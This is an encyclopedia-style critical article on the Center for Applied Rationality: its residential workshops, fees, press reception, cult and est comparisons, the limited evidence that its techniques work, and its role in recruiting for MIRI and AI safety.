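# Criticism of the Center for Applied Rationality, Including Comparisons to a Cult

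## What CFAR's workshops are, and the first objections to their price and style

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs residential workshops on how to think and make decisions better. It has attracted criticism since its early years. Journalists have likened the workshops to expensive self-help, former participants and staff have questioned the techniques and the motives behind them, and some people who worked near the organization have said it shares features with cults.

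Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Andrew Critch and Michael Smith founded CFAR in 2012. Galef hosted the podcast Rationally Speaking, Salamon was a mathematician, Critch was a research scientist, and Smith, who also goes by Valentine, was a math and science educator. They belonged to the rationalist community, a movement that grew up around the online forum LessWrong and the Sequences, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. Its members tried to rid their minds of biases and to reason in probabilities. The founders wanted to apply these practices to everyday life, according to Magzter's *58 minutes with Julia Galef*.

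Accounts of their motive differ. In CFAR's *Applied Rationality Workshops*, the staff write that some of them were "extreme fans" of the Sequences and of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, and that they then tried the techniques on people in real life. Jennifer Kahn, a journalist who attended a workshop and wrote about it for the New York Times Magazine in January 2016, emphasized AI. In her account, preserved in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Yudkowsky had found that people reasoned badly about the danger of advanced AI or dismissed it, and Salamon offered to work on that problem in 2011. Salamon had been at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's nonprofit for research on the danger of advanced AI, since 2008.

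MIRI provided CFAR's original funding and shared its Berkeley office with it. CFAR was legally a separate organization, incorporated in July 2011 (at first as the Feynman Foundation) and with its own tax exemption, so an essayist in The New Atlantis was legally wrong to write that MIRI ran it. People have argued ever since about how far CFAR still served MIRI's purposes.

CFAR (2025) says on its website that it ran about 60 immersive workshops between 2012 and early 2020. The pandemic stopped large events, and in June 2020 the staff announced a sabbatical. CFAR was mostly quiet for the next five years, which its staff later attributed to "narrative bankruptcy", though they ran some free experimental workshops in Prague in 2022. In September 2025 CFAR announced its return. CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* describes that month's workshop as the first mainline one since 2022. A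 second followed near Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and CFAR (2026) scheduled another for that autumn. Salamon, president since Galef stepped down in 2016, leads the revived organization. It now prefers the name "A Center for Applied Rationality", to avoid implying that it is the one canonical center. After readers complained about the grammar, Salamon asked people to use the new name only when convenient.

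### Inside a workshop

A workshop lasts four and a half days, from Wednesday evening to Sunday night or Monday morning. About 25 guests live on site with a dozen or so staff and volunteers. They eat together and usually share bedrooms, and CFAR estimates that they spend more than twelve hours a day in classes and conversation.

On the first evening each guest writes a "bugs list". A former guest explained in *CFAR Workshop in Hindsight* that a bug, a term from programming, is anything in a person's life that bothers them, large or small. Guests also list things they would like to start doing and other goals. The later classes draw on these lists, so people practice on their own problems instead of invented ones. This is probably the most important fact about the format, because it gives the exercises a purpose but also leads guests who take the instructions seriously to discuss private matters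 with near-strangers early on.

CFAR's *Sample Schedule* lists the activities for each day. In trigger-action planning, participants link an intended action to a concrete cue; CFAR acknowledges that this closely resembles what psychologists call implementation intentions. In goal factoring, they identify the separate aims a course of action is supposed to serve and judge each one. In pair debugging, two people help each other with problems. An evening session on "comfort zone expansion" invites participants to test their social fears by, for example, singing in public or asking a stranger for something. On the third day, in an exercise CFAR named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, they ask what the most important problem in their life is and what stands in the way of solving it. Those who wish can continue in small circles after dinner. Much of the last day goes to "Questing", in which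 partners take turns of about ten minutes, one working on whatever they like while the other assists.

One attendee flew from Australia for the Austin workshop and described it in *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, though it took place in January 2026. Classes had six to ten students and one instructor. The best began with about 20 minutes of practical examples, followed by 40 minutes of paired practice with a worksheet. In a class on question substitution, the habit of answering an easier question than the one at hand, the writer realized they had mistakenly been judging other people's happiness by imagining their own mind in the other person's place. Attendees also joined sharing circles of three people, with blankets, in a warm cabin, and the writer reports that "some people cried."

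The writer's most concrete gain came from talking through a research project with instructors, which saved at least 20 hours of work. They conceded that this was ordinary professional advice, probably available elsewhere, but doubted that they would have raised the subject in a less open setting. They found the classes uneven. Months later they still did not fully understand "who-ness", a newer idea in the curriculum that some people had compared to Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. Counting the day spent on flights, they were unsure that the trip had been worthwhile. The writer was sympathetic, having decided beforehand that better thinking tools would be worth almost any price, so their doubts are stronger evidence than their praise.

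CFAR advertises "96 hours of fully immersive instruction", which is four full days, including time for sleep. The Austin guest counted about six hours of classes a day, plus several hours of group activities and circles.

### The press coverage of 2014 to 2016

Early coverage was mild. In January 2014 The Wall Street Journal described a workshop in Ossining, New York, where 23 participants learned, among other things, to set goals by thinking of their future self as a different person. Vice's *The ‘Rationality’ Workshop That Teaches People to Think More Like Computers*, from May 2016, opens with a favorable story about one participant, a friend of the reporter who had tried for years to make a habit of swimming. Some months after spending five days in a cramped hostel with about three dozen others, she was swimming two or three times a week.

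Kahn's article caused most of the argument. She found the techniques useful for changing her own habits but criticized the groupthink, the jargon and the lack of privacy. The setting explains much of her criticism. According to the long extracts in Isegoria's *The Happiness Code* (2016), CFAR had put 48 people into a single house in San Leandro, California, with spare mattresses on the floors. Nearly all the participants were in their early to mid-twenties. Over four days Kahn heard people talk only about rationality, and as far as she could tell nobody went out, even to a park half a mile away. She was describing a single workshop with 36 paying guests, and CFAR now takes about 25. The schedule now includes a beach trip and a walk along nearby cliffs, though guests take those as a group too.

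Within days, the local news site SFist used her article to mock CFAR. Its writer told rationalists to stop paying CFAR, dwelt on the $3,900 fee and the "bargain-basement" conditions, and called the program "about as science-driven as Scientology". The piece contains no original reporting on the workshops. Much of it concerns taste (a guest with his hand in a pan of curry, Yudkowsky's plans to have his body frozen) or association (one participant worked for Lumosity, a brain-training company that had just agreed to pay $2 million over unfounded health claims). None of that bears on whether the workshop was worth its price. The writer made one sharper observation, that the people possibly overpaying were very intelligent and prided themselves on thinking for themselves.

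A more thoughtful objection came from a Guardian columnist, whose piece also ran in Gulf Times as *Can you make your own happiness*. He thought Kahn had made the workshop sound "a bit cultish" but accepted that the tricks were useful. The rationalists he had met lived in their heads and treated personal troubles as engineering problems, so he thought a course in more of the same was the last thing they needed. He suggested yoga, gardening or prayer instead, and proposed that people should generally avoid whichever self-improvement scheme attracts them most. He noticed that, by this rule, a skeptic of rationality training ought to sign up. The rule also fits poorly with ordinary experience, since people often want the thing that helps them.

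LessWrong readers were cheerful about Kahn's article, *The Happiness Code*. The person who posted the link called it "mostly quite positive" apart from some eye-rolling at MIRI, cryonics and polyamory. Another reader pointed out that its most grandiose quotations from Yudkowsky dated from 2001 or earlier. The useful criticism came from people who wanted CFAR to do better. One asked it to publish success rates for every cohort, and another also wanted the number of refund requests. A third read the comments at the New York Times and reported that some of the hostility came from shock at the price, and some from the workshop reminding people of est.

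### The comparison with self-help seminars

Est was a program of long, harsh group seminars that Werner Erhard sold in the 1970s. A commenter at Isegoria recalled its reputation for not letting people go to the restroom. CFAR's workshops resemble est in other ways, but nobody has reported that kind of restriction at CFAR. The schedule has breaks and a long lunch, and staff tell guests that they can step away at any time.

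Both formats remove people from their routines for several intense days and ask them to talk about their lives in front of strangers. Like many seminar companies, CFAR also offers a continuing social circle afterwards. An early notice, *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)*, promised guests a place in all future alumni events, parties and online forums. The content overlaps as well. Someone who had attended a free workshop in Prague in 2022 commented under the 2025 announcement that the techniques were good but did not feel very different from a time-management course combined with group coaching. The same commenter suspected that the atmosphere of commitment, including paying $5,000, produced some of the benefit, and that it could be unhealthy for some guests.

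Salamon has accepted much of this. Another commenter quoted her earlier remark that she had taken a long time to see the proper context of rationalism, and that half of it was the human potential movement, the postwar culture of encounter groups and personal-growth seminars that also produced est. SFist advised its readers to spend their money instead at the Esalen Institute, where much of that movement began. Salamon has also said that other events carry similar psychological risks. Organizers of meditation retreats and of Landmark, est's successor, had told her that such events occasionally trigger mania or psychosis in people prone to it. CFAR now advises anyone with such a history to stay away or at least consult a psychiatrist. Among about 1,800 people who had attended its longer events, she knew of two full episodes at or soon after a workshop, and she knew of one more among people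 who had signed up but not yet attended. These are only the cases she heard about, and they are too few to show whether the workshops raise the risk.

CFAR's business is less like est's. CFAR is a tax-exempt charity with no owners to take a profit. Its handbook, about 200 pages long, is free to read, whereas seminar companies normally guard their material. It gives scholarships and offers refunds. The restart notice lists cheaper alternatives to attending, such as a camping trip with friends and a few techniques from the handbook. The LessWrong reader who raised the comparison with est also noted that CFAR did no upselling. That needs a small qualification, because the 2017 calendar included two "Tier II" workshops and CFAR says that most of its donations and grants come from former guests. Charitable status rules out private profit, but the people running a charity can still want guests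 to give it their loyalty or their careers.

### The fee and CFAR's reasons for it

| When | Highest fee | Lowest standard fee |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2020 | $3,900 | $3,900, with some financial aid |
| Prague, 2022 | free | free |
| September 2025 | $5,000, for incomes above $170,000 | $2,000, for guests under 25 or with incomes below $75,000 |
| June 2026 | $4,900, for incomes above $175,000 | $1,900, on the same conditions |

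All these prices include room and board. In the 2025 notice, Salamon pointed out that $3,900 in 2012 equals roughly $5,500 today, so even the top rate is lower in real terms than the original one. The choice of starting year helps her case, because $3,900 in 2020, when CFAR last charged the old fee, equals about $4,900 today. The change is still a large cut for the typical guest. The median age is 25, and many students would pay around half the old price before adjusting for inflation.

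CFAR has justified the fee by its own costs and by the workshop's value, and the two arguments are in some tension. In the notice, Salamon wrote that the money should cover each workshop and a little of the organization's standing expenses, and that CFAR hoped roughly to break even. She did not necessarily claim that the classes would be worth the price to any given reader, and she said that guests who felt two weeks later that they were not could ask for a refund. In its FAQ, CFAR also argues from value, calling the price an "appropriate expression" of what the workshop is worth and saying that most participants feel the skills pay for themselves within a year. It says there that the fee also covers about half of its operating expenses, and that a fairly high price lets it subsidize guests who cannot pay. The argument from cost is easier to defend, because a feeling that the skills have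 paid for themselves is weak evidence when it comes from people who have just spent several thousand dollars on them.

In the 2016 LessWrong discussion, one reader compared the workshops to therapy, which is a fairer standard than SFist's. The reader guessed that a workshop cost less than a year of therapy and wondered which had better results. The same reader asked whether a series of one-day sessions might work. CFAR had tested a cheaper workshop of a day and a half in October 2014, but it kept the long format. Salamon's reason is that guests spend the first two days getting used to one another and have frank conversations after that.

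In her year-end post for 2025, Salamon, CFAR's president, gave a less flattering explanation of why people paid. She wrote that many customers in the first period were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers. They had heard that a workshop would make them better at this, and they balked less at $3,900 because they counted it as a charitable expense. The instructors had also presented themselves as people with knowledge worth paying for. She says CFAR has given up both selling points and does not know whether it can stay solvent without them. By her account, the price rested partly on a promise about the world's future that no guest could check, which is a more serious criticism than anything in SFist.

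Complaints about the crowded houses and the price soon faded, but others from the same coverage lasted. The readers who asked for success rates had noticed how little evidence CFAR could offer that its techniques worked. Kahn had described AI as part of CFAR's founding from the start, and critics later charged that the workshops were a way of recruiting people for AI safety. The Guardian columnist wrote "a bit cultish" in passing, but people close to CFAR later made the accusation in earnest.

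## Whether the techniques work and can be tested

CFAR has some evidence that people are better off a year after a workshop, which is roughly what the LessWrong readers asked for in 2016, but almost no evidence that the techniques are the reason. Participants also get four days away from their routines, new friends and a lot of frank conversation, any of which could affect their next year.

### Three techniques and the research behind them

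Goal factoring is a way of questioning an activity that takes a lot of time or effort. The person lists every purpose the activity serves, then imagines a button that would deliver all of those benefits without the activity. If they would hesitate to press the button, the list is missing something and they keep looking. Once the hesitation is gone, they look for ways to get each benefit with less time or effort, though they may still keep the activity.

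*Participant Handbook* (Sabien, 2021), the CFAR manual that Sabien largely wrote as an employee, gives an example from Michael Smith, one of CFAR's founders. Smith was teaching while commuting between two cities, and he resented the hours he spent grading. He wrote down that grading gave students feedback, helped him see how well he was teaching, showed that he cared and was competent, and motivated the class. He still hesitated over the imaginary button, so he added to the list. Then he wrote down alternatives without worrying whether they were sensible, such as paying someone else to grade, switching to multiple-choice tests, or assigning grades at random and seeing whether dealing with the complaints took less time than grading. This gave him the idea of having students grade one another.

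A trigger-action plan links an action to a cue. The cue should be hard to miss and the action small. Someone who wants to use the stairs more might choose the squeak of the building's front door as the cue. Sabien suggests that the action be looking at the stairs rather than climbing them, because climbing takes willpower. The person closes their eyes and rehearses the sequence ten times. They add only one or two plans at a time and check a written list of them at the end of the week.

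Internal Double Crux is for inner conflicts, such as when a person thinks they should apply for a new job but keeps not doing it. The person names the two sides and argues for each in turn. While arguing for one side, they must acknowledge whatever is right in the other's case and look for their own side's "crux", a belief that, if false, would change that side's position. They continue until neither side objects to a plan. The method adapts Double Crux, CFAR's procedure for two people who disagree, and borrows from Internal Family Systems, a psychotherapy that treats the mind as a collection of parts with their own fears and aims.

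Trigger-action plans have by far the strongest research support. Sabien cites a 2006 review by the psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran, who combined 94 studies with 8,461 participants and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. In the 34 studies about personal or health goals, the average was 0.59. This is good evidence for the central idea, but it comes from the psychologists' version of the method. CFAR extends the method to use thoughts and feelings as cues, and to include plans that remind people to make plans.

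Sabien labels goal factoring "anecdotally strong", the third of five grades of confidence, which means that it has little or no formal research behind it but that CFAR refined it using participants' feedback. He also states that it does not come from any particular body of psychological research. He wrote most of this material in 2016, and the later web version of the chapter, *Goal Factoring*, has the same label.

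### Untestable, or only untested

Critics who call CFAR's techniques unfalsifiable argue that if a technique counts as a success whenever it feels convincing to the person using it, and every failure is blamed on how they used it, then no result can count against the technique.

Parts of the handbook invite the charge that CFAR's techniques can't be tested. In the preface, CFAR tells readers to judge usefulness by whatever standard they already use, and warns that someone who practices from the text alone may end up doing something quite different from what the staff intended. Sabien writes that someone who keeps noticing the stairs, as the technique reminds them to, but still takes the elevator has "a different sort of bug". These remarks are reasonable, since people do misread instructions and a reminder can't overcome every reluctance. But if successes count in a technique's favor and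 failures don't count against it, it will seem to work whatever happens.

The fault here is in the scoring, which CFAR could have changed. It could have asked 200 people to name a commitment they resented, randomly assigned half of them to an hour of goal factoring, and had the rest spend an hour thinking it over in their own way. Three months later it could have asked how much time the commitment still took and whether anyone regretted a change. Trigger-action plans are even easier to test, because someone can count the climbs. Internal Double Crux is harder to test because it aims at a feeling of inner agreement, but CFAR could still have checked whether the person in the example applied for the job. Goal factoring and Internal Double Crux are therefore untested, not untestable. That is a milder criticism of the ideas but a harsher one of CFAR, because it had enough guests over the years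 to run such experiments.

### The randomized trial of 2012

CFAR ran one small randomized trial of the whole workshop. According to Vice, it accepted 50 people in the summer of 2012 and randomly chose 25 of them to attend. It then surveyed both groups and people close to them, with a follow-up about a year later. Because the choice was random, the 25 who stayed home show roughly what would have happened to the others without a workshop. Those who attended became less neurotic, meaning less prone to anxiety and low moods, and gained in self-efficacy, the belief that they could accomplish their goals. The Vice article did not separate the friends' answers from the attendees' own. The difference matters because friends had less reason to believe that the workshop had been worthwhile.

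The trial was too small to settle much. With 25 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is larger than the average for trigger-action plans in the 94 studies. Using the surveys CFAR took beforehand lowers that threshold to about 0.6 if people's earlier and later scores correlate at 0.7, but few courses of any kind change a personality trait by that much.

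Small trials also exaggerate effects, because only an unusually large difference reaches statistical significance in a group this size, and such a difference is likely to be partly luck. Dan Keys, who ran CFAR's surveys, reported in *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) that both findings had passed a fairly strict test (p < .01), but he warned that the trial had few people and many outcome measures. Researchers who check many outcomes will usually find an apparent effect in at least one of them.

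CFAR was slow to publish even this. When Keys posted his 2015 report on LessWrong, a member of the 2012 control group complained that the earlier results had never been published and said this made the new ones harder to trust. Keys replied that he had thought the trial too small to be informative, and that leaving it unpublished had been a mistake. Someone answering questions for CFAR had earlier said it would probably run another randomized trial in 2015, but Keys's list of before-and-after workshop surveys up to November 2015 does not include one.

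### One year after a workshop

The 2015 report is the best evidence CFAR has. Between February 2014 and April 2015, 196 people filled out a survey about a week before their workshop. On average about a year later, 135 of them (69 percent) answered the same questions again. Their average age was about 27. The report has 24 outcome measures, of which these are the most informative:

| Measure | Change in standard deviations | Where a median guest would end up | Statistically significant |
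|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and finishing projects | 0.45 | 67th percentile | yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | 66th | yes |
| Satisfaction with work or school | 0.36 | 64th | yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | 59th | yes |
| Satisfaction with life as a whole | 0.17 | 57th | yes |
| Self-efficacy | 0.16 | 56th | yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | 55th | yes |
| Income | 0.05 | 52nd | no |
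| Hours worked | −0.10 | 46th | no |

The percentiles compare a participant after the workshop with the whole group before it. A gain of 0.17 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the group to just above it, and is the same size as about two and a half points on an IQ scale. That would be a worthwhile gain from four days if the workshop caused it and it lasted, though few people would notice it in a friend.

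Thirteen of the 24 measures improved significantly, when luck alone would produce about one. The largest changes are the least trustworthy, because they came from questions about projects and emotions that CFAR wrote itself, and Keys acknowledged that the workshop teaches people which answers are desirable. For example, someone taught to plan for obstacles will know to say that they do. Scores on the established personality scales changed by 0.24 at most. Income and hours worked, which are harder to exaggerate, did not improve, but many participants were students, and a year is a short time for a workshop to raise anyone's pay.

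The share of guests in a romantic relationship rose from 58 to 67 percent, which accounted for most of the gain in romantic satisfaction. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many single people in their twenties would have found a partner that year anyway.

The results on cognitive biases matter most, because CFAR set out to correct them, but they provide very little evidence either way. Keys tested for overconfidence, anchoring (whether an irrelevant number swayed people's estimates) and framing (whether the wording of a choice changed what people chose). To stop people from remembering the answers, he gave each question to half the group before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. This left so few answers to each question that he could not detect any of the three biases even before the workshop, so he could not have detected a reduction afterwards.

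The remaining question was a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Guests had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married, but most people say they cannot tell. Before the workshop, 34 percent of guests got it right, and afterwards 43 percent did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With about 60 people in each half, the study could have reliably detected an improvement only if the figure had risen to nearly 60 percent.

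### What else could explain the gains

The 2015 study had no control group, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to come and then keep them away for a year. Without one, the gains could have causes other than the workshop. People who choose to travel across a country and pay CFAR's fee to improve their lives are probably trying other things too. Many may also sign up when they feel stuck, and such periods tend to pass by themselves (regression to the mean). Apart from the reasoning questions, every measure was self-reported. A third of participants never answered the second survey, and they may have been the disappointed ones.

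Keys examined these objections in more detail than most workshop providers would. If everyone who dropped out had gained nothing, the effects would shrink by about a third, and the effect on life satisfaction would fall from 0.17 to 0.12. He doubted that the effects were that much smaller, because he had kept contacting people from the last two workshops until 88 percent had answered, and their average gain was the same as everyone else's. Ordinary maturing also seemed an unlikely explanation, because conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 a year at the participants' age, and those who answered after fifteen months had improved no more than those who answered after six.

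That comparison does not rule out regression to the mean, since a bad period that ended within six months would produce the same pattern. Keys had little evidence on this point. He asked five colleagues whether guests tend to arrive at a high or a low point in their lives, on a scale from −10 to 10. Their answers ranged from −4 to 3 and averaged 0.4, and all five said they were unsure.

*Effects of a theory-based smartphone intervention to decrease neuroticism* reports a randomized study of 426 people who followed six-week programs on their phones. Neuroticism fell by 0.18 to 0.38 standard deviations across the groups, compared with 0.13 in CFAR's study. The two results are not directly comparable, because the phone study targeted neuroticism specifically and CFAR waited a year before measuring. Still, people who are trying to change can report gains of this size without attending a multi-day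 residential workshop.

Even a perfect version of this study would not show whether the techniques themselves work. Keys counted any effect of attending as an effect of the workshop, including making a friend or coming to think of oneself as the kind of person who goes to rationality workshops.

### How CFAR decided what to teach

A LessWrong post, *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, later asked why CFAR did not track established psychological measures from one workshop to the next. Keys answered that CFAR still collected them and analyzed them in large batches, but that they were little use for improving classes because the results arrived months late, a single workshop had too few participants to separate a real change from noise, and no measure could show whether a new version of the class on trigger-action plans was better than the old one. He regarded the measures mainly as a check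 that the workshop was doing something. Yearly surveys do have these problems, but small experiments on single classes would have avoided each of them, which is an argument for running such experiments.

For its 2017 impact report, CFAR used a different measure, "increase in expected impact". Staff read former guests' survey answers and counted those who were now on a path the staff considered high-impact, who had improved on their old path, and for whom CFAR had played a significant part. Eighteen percent of those surveyed met all three criteria. The critic objected that people were reconstructing their own histories and that the results couldn't be compared with anything because nobody else used the measure. CFAR was also evaluating itself, using its own view of which careers do the most good.

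Salamon, CFAR's president, has since offered what she called "low-quality thoughts" on why CFAR did not get further with an art of rationality that really worked. By her account, classes survived more because the staff believed in them than because they helped people make progress on problems outside CFAR, which is close to the charge of unfalsifiability. She had expected work on AI safety to serve as a "reality tether", a hard outside problem on which better thinking would be visible, but concluded that it had not done this well enough. Several readers replied that AI safety was a poor choice because it gives so little quick feedback. Salamon partly disagreed, saying that some basic questions about intelligence do give feedback and had improved the curriculum.

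Salamon also turned against one of the three techniques, Internal Double Crux. In hindsight, she guessed that it had often led people to use fluent verbal reasoning to override the parts of their mind that were worse at putting their case into words, even when the verbal reasoning was wrong. A reader who had learned the technique was puzzled, remembering that the instructions explicitly warned against this. Both may be right, because the reader was defending the technique as CFAR taught it, while Salamon was judging it by what people did with it, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to try it. Her change of mind shows that experience could count against a CFAR technique, though the change took years and was based on impressions.

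Another commenter knew of no sustained effort at CFAR to build a test of rationality. People had looked at the problem for a while, found it hard and moved on to something more promising. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, who had advised CFAR, published work on such a test in 2016. The commenter guessed that nobody at CFAR had read it, except perhaps Keys.

Former guests gave a warmer account in the same discussion. One said that workshops had permanently increased their sense of agency, but that they would be surprised if this had happened to most participants. Another gave CFAR partial credit for their whole life since 2015 and compared its effect to fertilizing soil, where nobody can predict what will grow. Salamon made a more modest claim, that people often "wake up" for about four days and, to a lesser extent, for several months afterwards. These stories are sincere and some are probably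 true, but people who got nothing out of a workshop have less reason to discuss it years later.

The most useful testimonial came from someone who had never attended a workshop because they found the workshops "far too culty". They had read the 2019 handbook and still used several of its techniques, and trigger-action plans had become a core part of how they approached things. The workshop house, new friends and money spent can't explain this. Trigger-action plans are also the technique with the best research behind it.

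### The essay of June 2026

A former organizer of LessWrong events in Saint Petersburg revived the argument in June 2026 with an essay on the forum. The essayist had taken a workshop in Moscow modeled on CFAR's, practiced from the handbook, and tried to teach the material in a program that failed. Later, in psychotherapy, they decided that much of what they had been trying to achieve was unhealthy. They now consider almost all of CFAR's techniques useless, though they warn against giving their own experience too much weight.

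They mainly argue that many of the techniques do not correct any documented bias. Some do, such as CFAR's exercise of imagining that a plan has failed and asking why, which addresses people's habit of underestimating how long things take. But goal factoring and Internal Double Crux do not. The essayist suspects that people already do what goal factoring prescribes, unconsciously and in scattered moments, and that Smith would probably have thought of letting students grade each other without it. Even if the technique sometimes helps, nobody has shown how to recognize when. People would make themselves neurotic if they used it on everything, and would miss the occasions that mattered if they used it rarely.

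The point about biases damages CFAR's claim to apply the science of human error much more than it damages the case for the techniques, because a method can be useful without correcting a bias. Shopping lists are useful in this way, and so are trigger-action plans, which the essayist also dislikes. The suspicion about Smith is a better objection. The experiment with 200 people would test it, because the comparison group would spend the same hour thinking as they ordinarily do.

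The essayist also argues that people with anxiety, painful inner conflicts or chronic trouble getting started often need therapy, but are drawn to rationality training because fixing the flaws of the human mind feels grander than fixing their own. The essayist thinks Internal Double Crux is especially risky because it uses a method from therapy at a retreat. Salamon's doubts about the technique give some support to this concern. The essayist concedes that the evidence for therapy is also uncertain, but therapists have training and see the client again the following week.

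Other parts of the essay are weaker. The essayist treats the end of CFAR's workshops as a sign that they had failed, but CFAR had resumed them the previous autumn. Closing would have proved little anyway, since useful courses run out of money and useless ones can sell for decades. The essayist is more careful with the 2015 study, and declines to use its null results on biases as supporting evidence because they call the study terrible.

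One commenter, who had read the summary and skimmed the rest, replied that rationality was never especially good at making people happy and well adjusted. They thought it helped mostly with ambitious and confusing projects, with sudden disruptions such as the pandemic, and with being a citizen who can follow a public argument. On this view, both the essayist and CFAR, in its surveys, were looking for the wrong benefits. The commenter may be right, but then most of CFAR's favorable numbers don't measure the main benefits of rationality, because they concern happiness, personality and satisfaction with work. Keys had noted in 2015 that his study did not focus on the accuracy of guests' beliefs or their effect on the world.

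## Recruitment for AI safety, and what CFAR changed in 2025

Many of CFAR's donors cared most about how many guests went on to work on AI risk, which the 2015 survey did not measure. Critics therefore accused CFAR of being a recruiting operation. Guests paid $3,900 for general training in reasoning, while CFAR, its donors and some of its staff valued them as possible AI safety researchers.

Recruiting isn't wrong in itself. Professors look for future doctoral students among those who pay tuition, and few students mind, because they know about it and can ignore it. It would be worse if CFAR had sold classes on planning mainly to find AI researchers and had hidden this from the guests. Staff can also influence people simply by paying attention to them. An instructor who never mentions AI may still spend more time with a guest who is good at mathematics and invite that guest back, and after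 a few years the community consists largely of such people. Good evidence shows that CFAR recruited openly and that staff favored some guests because of AI, but the evidence of deliberate concealment is weaker.

### The announcement of December 2016

Until late 2016, people generally understood CFAR to be "cause-neutral", meaning it taught reasoning without favoring any particular use for it. On December 3, Salamon (2016) wrote in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR cared a lot about AI safety in particular. She thought poor group reasoning hindered the field more than a shortage of supporters did, so CFAR would try to improve thinking among the fairly small groups working on threats to humanity's survival.

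She had in mind students and researchers in AI, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks". She suspected that these people could raise humanity's odds of survival the most per dollar CFAR spent. She also wrote that CFAR had "been focusing on them" already, before the announcement.

Salamon promised that CFAR would teach general thinking skills and would not promote its own opinions about AI. She argued that making AI safe was a research problem on which nobody yet had opinions worth copying. She called this approach "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, a measure of the accuracy of predictions. The promise addresses a worry about indoctrination but not the charge of recruitment, because CFAR could teach people to think for themselves and still choose them for their usefulness to AI safety.

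One person who had really enjoyed that year's May workshop objected in the comments on *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*. They were very skeptical of much of MIRI's work, and had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate". The critics worry about attendees like this one, but the commenter already knew that the two organizations shared staff and offices, and did not complain of any pressure at the workshop.

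Another reader feared that guests would feel more pressure to accept the community's view of AI instead of thinking it through, and that outsiders might suspect a hidden agenda in CFAR's ordinary classes. The reader proposed two organizations, one for rationality in general and one for AI. Salamon guessed that there was too little money and staff to run a good second one. She said her co-founder, Julia Galef, was about to launch Convergence, a small project under CFAR that would take no position on AI.

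At least two small donors said they would stop giving, or probably would. One argued that CFAR's staff would spend nearly all their time with people who put AI first, and would be tempted to develop only the methods of reasoning that supported this priority. A more suspicious commenter asked whether AI had been CFAR's "endgame all along". A defender of the change partly agreed, saying that CFAR had long hoped to produce people able and motivated to solve the world's problems, and might not have publicized this well.

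Some people objected for the opposite reason. Salamon's follow-up, *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, begins with readers who thought AI safety was so important that CFAR should stay neutral, since an explicit focus on AI might put off some participants. Following this advice could have made CFAR's recruitment more effective but less honest, and to its credit, CFAR announced the focus anyway.

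The ordinary workshops continued, and Salamon said CFAR would spend about as much time developing them as before, partly because she valued an independent rationality community and partly because CFAR still needed the revenue. Guests with no interest in AI were now helping to fund an organization whose stated aim was AI safety. LessWrong readers could know this, but someone who heard about the workshop from a friend might not.

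Salamon had trouble describing the new mission. She added a postscript calling the aim "explicitly AI Safety", then deleted it after a reader objected to the framing. Zolayvar (2016) opened a debate about the change on the website Arbital with *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*. Salamon replied that CFAR should pursue rationality both "for its own sake" and because of existential risk, and asked for help stating this more clearly.

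### The programs that recruited for MIRI

CFAR ran some programs specifically to bring people to MIRI, including the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which lasted two to three weeks. Salamon later credited that program with "some great impacts", but also warned that living in workshop-like settings for weeks or months can harm people, even though a four-day workshop often helps them.

Around 2018 some CFAR staff started another program, AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). Its workshops were a lot like CFAR's, but they brought computer scientists together with people worried about AI, and the staff looked for guests who might work on MIRI's projects. MIRI covered the workshops' direct expenses and lent researchers to help run them.

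Arthur, a programmer who hoped to work at MIRI, described one of these workshops in a LessWrong post about failing to get the job. MIRI invited him before it knew how he had done on a two-day test project. He was surprised, but happy to have a free trip to California. At the workshop he took part in "circles", in which people sit together and talk about their feelings. As he understood it, he was supposed to be as honest as possible about his feelings while MIRI was considering him for an internship. He found this "extremely awkward". MIRI turned him down half a week after the workshop.

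The MIRI recruiter replied that Arthur had misunderstood what circling asks of people, but confirmed that the workshop had decided the matter. He had expected Arthur to know too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI immediately, but had thought inviting him was worth the risk. At the workshop, he concluded that his guess had been right. He believed he had warned Arthur about the awkwardness, and Arthur acknowledged that he might have forgotten. Salamon added that CFAR and MIRI ran AIRCS together, and that it was only partly a recruiting program for MIRI, since they hoped guests would go into various AI safety careers.

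Nobody hid the recruiting from Arthur, and he was glad overall that he had gone. But the format troubled him, because CFAR's workshops depend on people being candid about their fears and failures, which is hard to do in front of a possible employer.

### How much of CFAR was a "funnel"

In October 2021, in a discussion of Jessica Taylor's essay about her time at MIRI, a LessWrong commenter guessed that CFAR was "about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI", but said they could be wrong. Salamon answered that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was.

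Sabien, the main author of CFAR's handbook, gave a different account in the same discussion. He worked at CFAR full-time from October 2015 to October 2018 and ran its standard workshops for about the last two of those years. He wrote that between 2015 and 2018, most of CFAR's effort, programs and curriculum did not funnel people into MIRI. The exceptions were programs such as the summer fellowship, and the staff's habit of looking out at ordinary workshops for people who might suit MIRI. As he was leaving, AIRCS grew from a side project into one of the two or three most important things CFAR did.

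These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Salamon was talking mostly about the years after 2018 and Sabien mostly about the years before. The 60 percent figure is very rough, since an outsider guessed it and Salamon agreed without giving hours or budgets. Sabien's remark that staff also watched for recruits at ordinary workshops is more relevant to someone who paid to attend one in 2016 or 2017.

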